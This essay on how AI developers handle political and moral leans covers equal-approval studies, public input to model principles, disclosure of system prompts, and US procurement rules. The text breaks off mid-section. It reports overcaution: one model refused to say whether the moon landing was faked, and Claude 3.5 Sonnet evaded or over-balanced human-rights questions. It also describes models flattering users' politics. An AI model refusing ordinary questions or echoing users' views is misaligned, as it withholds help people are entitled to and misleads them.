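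| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answers scored only 0.06 lower with each side than answers that argued for that side, and they achieved maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's default answers resembled draft C in that the two sides liked them about equally, but other answers usually pleased both sides more. As a result, Grok's answers reached the frontier on only one issue.

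So a developer that removes its opinions from the default probably won't drive away many partisan users, at least in the United States. But some cases are harder than the averages suggest. On abortion, people on the conservative side approved of balanced answers 26% less than answers that argued their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such losses to people who object to any mention of the opposing case. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." Approval was also lower when the question was angry or slanted, as many real questions about guns are. Since people rated single answers in a survey, the study can't show whether they would keep using a balanced model for months.

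### When one camp is wrong, or there are three

Aiming for equal approval can favor an inaccurate answer. Suppose a user asks whether vaccines cause autism. An accurate draft says they don't, and 90% of people who accept the evidence approve of it, as do 20% of people who reject the evidence. Another draft calls the evidence mixed, and 45% of each group approve of it. Both drafts are on the frontier, but the inaccurate one has the smaller gap in approval between the groups.

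Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should push answers toward accuracy. Those objections might not be enough. If approval of the inaccurate draft among people who accept the evidence fell from 45% to 30%, its gap would be 15 points, far smaller than the accurate draft's 70. They leave the question to future work. Their study covers only issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and excludes factual questions such as whether the climate is changing.

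A developer could avoid the problem by discarding inaccurate drafts before asking anyone to rate the rest. The two camps could then judge whether an accurate answer about vaccines treats worried parents fairly. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), an earlier research proposal, likewise listed telling the truth and winning trust across political divides as separate goals. But someone at the company would still have to decide which claims are inaccurate.

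Adding a third camp causes a different problem, because a camp that rejects every fair answer can force a bad one on everybody else. Suppose some people want to ban most guns, others want stricter background checks, and others want fewer rules than now. A careful draft gets 60% approval from each of the first two camps but only 10% from the third, which dislikes any answer that takes a ban seriously. A useless draft says only that people disagree, and it gets 12% from each camp. The useless draft is on the frontier because the third camp slightly prefers it, and it wins because the gap between its highest and lowest approval is zero. It would also win if the developer maximized the lowest approval.

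The researchers mention that a developer could instead weight each camp's approval in proportion to its size. That would weaken a small camp's veto but also tilt the answer toward the largest camp.

Someone also has to decide how many sides there are. Stray and colleagues suggest a statistical method that divides n people into k sides and guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people. Among 1,000 people, a group needs 334 members if there are three sides and 50 if there are 20. The company doesn't have to judge whether a view is reasonable, but it still chooses k. The method also counts supporters without assessing their arguments, so it would have failed on slavery in 1850.

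### Asking the public

A developer can ask people to help write the principles its model is trained on, instead of asking them to rate the model's answers. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public.

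The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on how a chatbot should behave. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.

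Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 95% of a group of 700 people agree with a statement, but only 40% of the other 300 do. Overall, 78.5% of people agree, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. The cutoff was about 0.72, so the statement would have failed.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right, because the scoring protects a minority whose votes are distinctive enough for the software to identify it as a group, but not a small religious community whose members are spread across both groups.

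Anthropic used the results to train one model, and trained another in the same way with its own principles. About half of the ideas in the two lists of principles overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less social bias than Anthropic's on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while Anthropic's refused to answer.

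The two models' political leans did not measurably differ. The public's model did decline political questions more often, so its answers resembled those of every political group slightly less. Huang and colleagues changed only the principles, so both models shared the same training text and human ratings of helpfulness. If the lean came from those, new principles might not have removed it. A developer that adopts the public's principles therefore still has to test the model for its old lean.

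OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 English-reading people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts that OpenAI had selected. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

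The survey led OpenAI to revise its guidance on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Participants also supported a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company did not adopt it because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. That was probably sensible, since participants had judged individual answers and nobody had asked them to consider a mass campaign. It also shows that the public had only an advisory role. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

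*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later examined why participants preferred some answers. It released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. OpenAI's researchers drafted some of the criteria, and participants wrote others. Participants generally wanted an answer about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy to include evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, rather than a one-sided verdict.

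The researchers also made a shorter version by keeping at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt came from a manager who considered women too emotional to lead and asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants favored both a clear moral objection and a neutral, nonjudgmental tone. Neither criterion appears in the short version, so anyone who reads only that version will miss the disagreement about whether the model should moralize. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They released the criteria as a research tool and did not report training a model on them.

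In all these projects, the developer or its research partners chose the participants and the method. Anthropic's team set its cutoff so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as the company's own. OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which proposals to accept. The choice of participants could greatly affect the results on guns. A panel of Americans would probably include many people who regard gun ownership as a basic right, while a panel from 19 countries would include many who find that idea strange. Timing matters too, since many of the teams OpenAI funded in an earlier program to experiment with public input found that opinions changed frequently, sometimes from one day to the next.

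Seeking public input is still better than leaving the decision to staff alone. It can reveal that staff have mistaken their own view for common sense, and published votes let outsiders see when a company overrules the public.

### False balance and evasion

Critics have long complained that balanced journalism misleads people when one side has a much weaker case. In 1949 the United States adopted the Fairness Doctrine, which required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* notes the criticism that such neutrality can give fringe views equal airtime, and reports a widespread belief that many broadcasters responded by avoiding controversy altogether. A developer that tries to keep its opinions out of a model could similarly train it to give fringe views equal weight or to avoid controversial topics.

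Some models have applied balance too widely. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. This result supports limiting balance to questions that are really open, but it doesn't show that balance is wrong for gun control.

Few people seem to mind balanced answers to questions about values. In the study by Stray and colleagues, participants strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the default answers and 14% of the one-sided ones. Some complaints about the balanced answers concerned false balance, and others a lack of clarity.

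A balanced answer can also be too vague to be useful, such as "Gun policy is a complex issue with passionate views on both sides." A model can withhold its verdict and still explain what a proposed background check would require, whom it would cover and what researchers know about similar laws, even if those facts favor one side. Stray points out that a model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments or even lie. A model that only withholds its verdict doesn't have to do either.

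A real drawback of keeping opinions out is that some users will still want them. One participant praised Grok for answering a question about gun control immediately and without softening the answer. If the model withheld its opinions by default, that person could ask for the strongest case on either side but might never get a verdict.

### Flattery and hidden leans

Reflective neutrality carries the greatest risk of flattery. Unlike a therapist who only repeats a patient's thought, a model that adapts to a hunter's politics gives him new arguments for what he already believes. He may become more confident without hearing any objections. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) rejects reflective neutrality as a default, saying that ChatGPT shouldn't simply echo a user's view. The audit of personal ChatGPT accounts nevertheless found a small shift toward each user's side.

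Mirroring a user's politics is easier to defend when the user asks for it. If a hunter asks for a speech against a gun bill, he knows he is getting one side. If the model infers his politics from an old conversation about deer season, he may mistake a partisan answer for an impartial one. A developer can reduce this risk by letting memory affect details such as which state's laws to explain, but not which arguments to include.

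A model that answers every political question fairly may still show political bias in other work. If someone asks for five books about guns in America, four might be by supporters of gun control. If a student asks for a summary of a court ruling, the model might write two sentences about the majority's reasoning and six about the dissent. If a programmer asks for code that flags dangerous posts on a forum, the model might include "AR-15" in the list of warning words. The code would then flag posts by hunters and gun collectors, most of whom would never know that an AI model had chosen the words.

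Tests of political answers would miss all of these. In experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, models' preferences changed with the writing task, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

A developer can extend uniform treatment to such tasks. Its testers could ask for summaries of two rulings, one that upholds a gun law and one that strikes down a similar law, and check whether the dissent gets more space in one summary than in the other. They could also have people on both sides of an issue rate a reading list, as participants rated answers in the study of equal approval. Ratings would work less well for code, because few people on either side could read it. No team can test every task users might request, so a developer should describe a model that passes these tests as balanced on the tasks it has tested, not as free of opinions.

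### Civil servants and doctors

Some professions already expect people with strong opinions to keep them out of their work. Britain's Civil Service Code requires officials to serve the government equally well, whatever its politics or theirs. An official who opposes gun ownership may still have to draft a bill that relaxes the gun laws. If the evidence leads her to expect that the bill will increase deaths, she should tell the minister, then carry out the minister's decision.

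A civil servant has good reason to keep her political opinions to herself, because voters chose the government and did not choose her. Nobody elected an AI developer's staff either, so they have a similar reason for restraint. But a civil servant defers to a minister whom voters can remove, while a model defers to users and operators who may want opposite things. The comparison therefore supports keeping the staff's opinions out of a model's answer on a topic like gun laws, but it doesn't settle what should replace them.

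Doctors are a closer parallel, because people come to them individually for help and often can't check what they're told. Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors not to express personal beliefs, including political ones, in ways that exploit a patient's vulnerability or are likely to cause distress. A good doctor still tells patients that smoking causes cancer, rather than presenting it as an open debate. If a patient is suicidal, the doctor should ask about guns at home and explain that having one there increases the risk of suicide, but shouldn't use the appointment to campaign for a gun ban.

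People disagree about where safety advice ends and political opinion begins. In 2011 Florida restricted doctors' freedom to ask patients about guns. Supporters of the law saw the questions as political intrusion, while many doctors saw them as ordinary safety advice. A federal appeals court struck down most of the law in 2017 on free-speech grounds. A developer faces the same dispute when its model mentions safe storage to someone who asked only which rifle to buy.

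Professional reticence is also enforced. A civil servant can lose her job for partisan conduct, and a medical regulator can stop a doctor from practicing. But a developer that writes its own objectivity rule also decides whether it has broken that rule, unless an outside body has the power to check.

Mediators show that reticence isn't always necessary for trust. Stray and colleagues justify neutrality on the grounds that it can keep both sides' trust, but they note that a mediator with close ties to one side of a conflict can sometimes succeed. In such cases, though, the parties usually know about those ties.

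## Telling people what the default favors

A developer that leaves a moral or political lean in the model's default behavior, or fails to remove one, could tell users which way the answers lean. Users would then be in a similar position to people working with a mediator whose ties to one side are known.

### Four things to disclose

A developer can publish the behavior it intends, usually in a behavior specification, and the instructions the model actually receives, such as the system prompt. It can also publish measurements of how the finished model leans, and explain who made the decisions behind all this and why.

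A company can be open about its intentions and conceal everything else without publishing anything false. Suppose a company promises in a specification that its model will give each view attention in proportion to the support it has among experts, and a user asks whether her city should cap rents.

| What the developer could disclose | The facts in this invented case | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behavior | The model gives views attention in proportion to expert support | Yes |
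| Actual instructions | The system prompt tells the model to count only economists as experts on rent caps | No |
| Measured lean | In the company's own test, 82 of 100 answers gave more space to the case against caps | No |
| Who decided, and why | Two managers added the instruction after a landlords' association, a large customer, complained | No |

The hidden instruction is consistent with the published rule, because economists are experts and most of them are skeptical of rent caps. A tenants' group would want researchers who study eviction and homelessness counted as experts too. But the user doesn't know that anyone chose which experts to count, so she can't object to the choice.

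Publishing the system prompt would show people the instruction, but it would not reveal a lean that came from training. People could learn the direction and size of the lean from a published test result, though not its cause.

### What developers publish now

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced that the company was placing the document, which describes how its models are intended to behave, in the public domain and releasing prompts it had used to test whether models follow it. OpenAI later explained that one purpose of making intended behavior public is to help people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature." Because the objectivity rule is published, a user who sees ChatGPT campaign for rent caps unprompted could report a defect rather than only say that she disliked the answer.

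The Model Spec is a poor guide to what a model does today, because OpenAI usually writes it to describe behavior up to three months ahead. The company also says the public version may omit details, although it calls that version fully consistent with the behavior it intends. The secret instruction about economists would meet that standard. The Spec also covers only the model, so it doesn't fully describe the effects of product features such as ChatGPT's memory.

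OpenAI is more guarded about actual instructions. Under its October 2025 text, a model should keep the wording of system messages private by default, and it shouldn't confirm or deny that confidential instructions exist. In one example, a system message bans the word "delve" and a user asks whether the instructions include that word. The approved reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that." OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual but doesn't hand it to customers.

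Some instructions to a model can reasonably be kept secret. An operator may have private business rules, and an instruction not to reveal dangerous information may itself contain that information. Neither reason justifies hiding an instruction about how to describe rent caps.

OpenAI does limit the secrecy. If an operator tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should mention that it can't answer in miles, because giving kilometers without comment would mislead the user. But this protection doesn't apply to instructions marked as confidential. For its own consumer products, OpenAI also promises transparency when it changes a model's behavior significantly through system messages or because of local law. It encourages operators to do the same but doesn't require it. Its promise never to use system messages to compromise objectivity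 in ChatGPT is valuable, but while those messages stay private by default, users mostly have to trust that OpenAI is keeping it.

xAI discloses more about instructions. It began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the South Africa episode. Outsiders can now compare versions and spot a new political instruction quickly, though the prompts gave no warning of Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions.

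xAI has published much less about measured leans. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, reports that the company first released Grok 4 without a system card, a developer's summary of a model's training, risks and test results. A later card acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what xAI had done to reduce it, and the card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias."

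Other companies have also published statements of intent. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that, according to press reports, explains the company's reasoning as well as its rules. Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. THE Journal reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Developers disclose least about individual decisions. OpenAI describes in general terms how it approves the Model Spec, but readers can't look up who decided that the model should give a balanced answer when asked whether to get a dog from a shelter or a breeder, or whether anyone at the company disagreed.

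### The American order on "woke AI"

Companies that sell models to the US government now face disclosure rules based on an executive order President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers followed two principles. One is "truth-seeking," which means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

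The other is "ideological neutrality." Models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user."

The rule for developers covers only what they do intentionally, so a lean that came from the training text without anyone choosing it doesn't break the rule. Because the rule exempts judgments that users can easily find, developers can comply by disclosing them. Trump directed the White House budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, a specification, evaluations or other documents, and to avoid demanding a model's internal parameters where feasible. Taken alone, the exception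 would let a company sell an agency a model instructed to favor rent caps, provided users could easily find the instructions. The separate requirement that models be neutral might still prohibit this.

The order binds agencies, which pass its terms to vendors through contracts. It doesn't regulate the ChatGPT that private citizens use, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. If a vendor breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

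The budget office's director, Russell Vought, issued the detailed guidance that December (Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Agencies must request a basic set of documents with every purchase and may ask for more. Sorted by kind of disclosure, the main requirements are:

| Kind of disclosure | Required with every purchase | Available if the agency asks |
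|---|---|---|
| Intended behavior | Acceptable use policy and user guides | How the model should respond when information is contradictory or open to interpretation |
| Actual instructions | Nothing specific | System prompts, content filters and changes made by resellers |
| Measured leans | Any scores in the model's summary card | Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests |
| Who decided, and why | Nothing specific | Changes made to comply with other governments' regulations |

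Vendors must also give users somewhere to report biased answers, though a general inbox is enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the guidance as relatively limited, because it bans no particular model and only requires information from vendors.

But that information goes to the agency, and the order's exception concerns what the end user can find. Someone who asks a benefits office's chatbot whether she qualifies for help may never see the documents. Hickok, whose organization has campaigned for public registers of government AI, complains that Americans often can't learn which agencies use which models. She also objects that vendors evaluate themselves, that reports of biased answers can go to the vendor instead of the government, and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable."

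Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy put the guidance into effect in May with its *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language. Vought's guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

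The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, made its own contract clause stricter and then much looser. Its March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles. The June draft required them to "ensure" compliance, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies criticized the June draft, and their complaints included the bias principles (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

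The version of the GSA clause that took effect on October 19 mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles," along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors now need only make "reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers. The clause may change again because GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

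### Whose idea of neutrality

One objection is that these rules replace the developer's opinions with the government's, and the order's text supports it. Trump listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that belong to DEI, which he called a destructive ideology. In doing so, he took a side on the contested question of how much systemic racism explains about American life. Suppose a housing official asks a model why mortgage rejection rates differ by race, and the model gives systemic racism as one explanation that some researchers defend. An official applying the order could call that answer dogma, though many people would call it balanced. All three of the order's examples of biased models, such as an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers, also mainly angered conservatives.

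Vought's version of the principle and GSA's June draft both omit the words "such as DEI." This makes the wording more even-handed, but officials would still have to decide what counts as dogma. GSA's current clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government," and suspend a model at any time. The June draft would have let the government keep its benchmarks secret until it penalized a contractor for bias. Vought's list of what agencies can ask vendors includes changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, but not changes made to please the U.S. government. A company that softened its model's answers about race to keep a federal contract might not have to tell anyone.

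Defenders can rightly reply that the government, as a customer, may choose what it buys, and that an agency needs some standard for its tools because it shouldn't give the public partisan answers. These points justify buying impartial models, but not adopting one administration's list of dogmas.

Imagining the other party in power helps separate the order's acceptable parts from the rest. A later president could change only "DEI" to "Christian nationalism", and many of the order's current supporters would be appalled. A requirement to publish system prompts would mean the same thing under either president. The objection is therefore much stronger against the reference to DEI and the government's open-ended tests than against the disclosure requirements, where it is weak.

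How agencies enforce the rules also matters. Hickok writes that a coalition including her organization warned the budget office that buying Grok violated the order, citing Grok's statements about a "white genocide" and others that appeared to cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. If agencies punished only left-wing bias, the neutral wording would hardly matter. But Hickok also found that the administration had not imposed the harsh penalties it threatened, so when she wrote in March 2026, there was clearer evidence of weak enforcement than of one-sided enforcement.

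### Whether knowing about a lean helps

Disclosure protects users only if they can act on it. The researchers who built the biased autocomplete tool told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI model had written the messages made no significant difference to this effect, although almost everyone believed the label. This is only indirect evidence about disclosing a bias, because the label doesn't tell readers which way a text leans.

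Warnings have worked better with search engines. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), Robert Epstein and colleagues had people research an election using results ranked to favor one candidate. With no warning, the ranking shifted voting preferences by 39% on the researchers' measure. An alert about the bias cut the shift to 22%, and a more detailed alert cut it to 14%. People who saw the alerts spent more time on lower-ranked results. The effect disappeared completely only when the list alternated between results favoring each candidate.

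The difference may be that search users had somewhere else to look, while someone who learns that an autocomplete tool is biased still sees only its suggestions. If that explanation is right, a general notice that a chatbot leans left will have little effect. A note saying "this answer gives more space to the case against rent caps," with a link to the case for them, might have more. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of notice in ordinary use of an assistant.

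People can also learn to discount a source they know well. In *Media Bias and Influence* (2011), Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found that newspaper endorsements of the Democrat in American presidential elections influenced readers less when they came from a left-leaning paper than from a neutral or right-leaning one. Those readers had years to learn a paper's politics, and an endorsement is an explicit recommendation. A slightly slanted summary of a housing policy is harder to discount because the slant isn't confined to a single claim.

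### When disclosure backfires

Research on conflicts of interest gives a more worrying result. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

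Advisers with an incentive to exaggerate suggested about $20 on average when they kept the incentive secret, and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. The estimators who knew discounted the advice more, by about $6 instead of about $3, but not by enough to offset the $4 increase. Disclosure therefore left them worse off, raising their average estimate from about $17 to about $18.

Cain and his coauthors suggested that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected people to apply to their advice, and partly because they felt less guilty once the other person had been warned. Publishing an AI model's lean doesn't itself increase the lean, but the staff who control it could react like the advisers. After announcing that its model leans left, a company may feel less obliged to correct the lean, or may let the next version lean further. Publishing the same measurement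 for every new version would at least expose such a change.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports another problem with disclosure. People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when they could decide in private. It is probably weaker with a chatbot, since few people worry about insulting one and anyone can close the window.

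### Declaring values in science

Philosophers of science have long debated whether researchers should declare their values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't keep values out of their conclusions. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

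Suppose a toxicologist thinks there is a probability p that a chemical is dangerous. A false alarm would cost a, and missing a real danger would cost b. The expected cost of calling the chemical safe is pb, and the expected cost of calling it dangerous is (1 − p)a. She should therefore call it dangerous when

pb > (1 − p)a, or p > a/(a + b).

Two toxicologists with the same evidence can agree that a substance has a 30% chance of being dangerous and still give the public opposite verdicts, because their values differ. One thinks missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she calls the substance dangerous if the chance is above 10%. The other thinks a false alarm is nine times as bad, so his threshold is 90%.

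Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this answer, and argued that settling on a probability also means deciding to accept something on incomplete evidence. More recent writers, including Daniel McKaughan and Kevin Elliott, have defended openness about values because it lets readers "backtrack," or work out what they would conclude from different values. Readers who know that the toxicologist put the probability at 30% and used a threshold of 10% can see that a threshold of 90% would change the verdict to "safe."

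A model can sometimes make backtracking this easy. Asked about rent caps, it could estimate how many tenants would avoid eviction and how many fewer apartments developers would build, then explain which priorities would lead someone to support or oppose the caps. That is much more useful than a note that the model leans left. But most answers, like most scientific studies, involve dozens of small choices about what to include and how to phrase it, and no user can reverse them all. Andrew Schroeder has proposed that scientists base such choices on values with democratic support instead of their own. His proposal resembles the projects that ask the public to write a model's principles.

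Openness can also make people trust a source less than it deserves. Stephen John argued in 2018 that many people wrongly expect good science to be free of values, so a scientist who discloses her values may seem less reliable than an equally careful colleague who does not. In a 2017 experiment, Elliott and colleagues found some support for this worry. Participants read about a scientist who assessed the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Acknowledging values tended to lower the scientist's credibility, but the effect depended on whether participants shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them.

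A company that discloses its model's moral and political leanings may lose customers to a competitor whose model leans just as much but that doesn't disclose it. This gives developers an incentive to say nothing, which is a good reason to require the same disclosures from every large developer instead of relying on voluntary disclosure.

### Leans nobody has noticed

A developer can't disclose a lean it hasn't noticed, and badly designed rules can reward it for not looking. Because Trump's order covers only intentional judgments, a company that never tests its model can honestly report that it knows of none. GSA's clause requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias, but a contractor that doesn't measure bias will seldom have anything to report. Disclosure rules therefore need to come with a duty to test for bias.

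A developer can always disclose how thoroughly it checked for slant. Suppose it checks 300 randomly chosen answers about housing policy and finds none slanted. If the true share of slanted answers were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^300, which falls to 5% when q is about 1%. The developer could then report, with 95% confidence, that less than about 1% of such answers are slanted.

The calculation assumes that the people checking the answers would recognize a slant. If everyone on the team thinks only economists count as experts on rent caps, an answer that quotes nobody else will look balanced to them. OpenAI's published test prompts measure whether a model follows the Model Spec, so they wouldn't reveal a slant in the Spec itself. A developer could help outsiders find slants its staff would miss by publishing a large random sample of test questions with the model's full answers.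 A tenants' group could then check the answers about rent, and a religious organization the advice about careers, without first persuading anyone at the company that they were slanted.

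## Standing behind openly held opinions

A developer can disclose that its model leans one way without saying whether it agrees. It could go further by having the model state certain moral opinions by default, publishing its reasons for them, and answering critics in its own name. Suppose the people who run an AI company study factory farming, which keeps chickens and pigs in crowded sheds to produce cheap meat, and conclude that it is wrong. When a user asks about factory farming, the company's model replies that the company considers it wrong and explains why.

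### If the company is right

People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them raised on factory farms. If factory farming is a serious wrong and the developer has good evidence of that, a model that answers a sincere question about it with two balanced paragraphs withholds something important from the person who asked. Reticence can look very bad in hindsight, as it would if a model had declined to take a position on slavery in 1850.

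This argument depends on the company having good reason for its view, and disagreement can weaken such reasons. The philosopher David Christensen describes two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it isn't her own, so both should become much less confident. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging it. On the conciliatory view, people should revise their judgment when they find that a peer disagrees. Cosker-Rowland (2017) examines what this view implies for moral beliefs. Many philosophers who know the arguments about eating meat still disagree about it, and if the company's staff regard them as peers, the staff should be less sure too.

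King (2012), in *Disagreement*, sets out and criticizes the argument for suspending judgment. He replies that a good peer is hard to find, because two people rarely have the same evidence and equal skill in weighing it. The company could say, for example, that most of its opponents have never been inside a poultry shed. Those opponents may not be its equals, but that doesn't show that its staff are better judges, and some opponents have worked in poultry sheds for thirty years.

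The number of people who disagree matters as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement suggests that learning that many of your peers disagree should probably lower your confidence. Numbers count for much less, though, when people have copied one another. Suppose the question about factory farming has a right answer, both answers start out equally likely, and each person who thinks about it independently has a 60% chance of being right. The odds that a view is correct are then

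(0.6/0.4)^d,

where d is the number of people who hold the view minus the number who reject it. If nine employees hold it and three outside reviewers reject it, d is 6, the odds are about 11 to 1, and the view is 92% likely to be right. But if all nine employees took their view from the same book, they count as roughly one judge. Then d is −2 and the probability is 31%. Colleagues who chose to work at the same company and read the same things are probably closer to the second case than they think.

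A company can share a moral opinion without being certain of it. If it is 70% confident that factory farming is wrong, it could have its model say that the practice is probably wrong and explain what might change the company's mind.

### Taking a company's word for it

Even if the company is right, its users might accept its conclusion without understanding it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking the question through, she asks a reliable friend and accepts the friend's answer that it is wrong. Many people feel that something is missing here, although they wouldn't mind if Eleanor had asked the friend for a train time. The paper discusses several explanations. Eleanor may lack moral understanding, which would let her explain why eating meat is wrong and work out what to think about eggs or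 leather. Relying on other people's verdicts might also damage her character.

David Enoch defends moral deference on the grounds that people have a duty to reduce their risk of wronging others. If Eleanor's friend judges better than she does, deferring to the friend makes her less likely to wrong the chickens, even if she can't explain her decision.

A model that answers "It's wrong" gives Eleanor little more than a verdict. The model would help her understand the issue by describing the birds' injuries, explaining why pain might matter in any species, and giving the best reply. Enoch's argument also requires a reliable adviser. Eleanor has known her friend for years and has seen how her friend's judgments turned out. She has no comparable record for an AI company, and the company's skill at building models is poor evidence of its judgment about animals.

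### A view with an owner

Outsiders can challenge an opinion more easily when a company states it openly. If the company publishes its case against factory farming, a farmers' association can check its figures on injured birds, an economist can ask what poorer families would eat if chicken cost twice as much, and journalists can ask whether the company's own cafeteria buys from factory farms. They would have little to challenge if the company's model only described chicken farming in slightly colder language than wheat farming.

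Standing behind an opinion takes more than openness about who changed an answer. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation." Elon Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. People could connect the new answer to Musk because he had complained in public, but he gave them no argument for it. According to KUNC (2026), a Colorado public radio station, Musk describes Grok as the answer to "woke" alternatives such as ChatGPT. xAI, however, describes Grok as free of ideological bias. A user who disagrees about birth rates is therefore arguing with an answer that xAI presents as objective rather than as its own opinion.

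A company also stands behind only the opinions it declares. A statement of principle wouldn't reveal a slant in the model's summaries of farm subsidy bills, so the company would still have to test for one. It shouldn't then adopt whatever slant the tests find. If a company finds that its model's answers favor a wealth tax and then announces its own support for one, critics can fairly suspect that the opinion came from the model. The announcement would be more convincing if the company had written down its reasons before testing the model.

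### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided

Newspapers print editorials, and few people want to stop them. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court rejected a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticized them. The Court held that editors, not the state, choose what goes into a paper. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) claims a similar freedom for AI companies, arguing that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, covers a developer's choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails.

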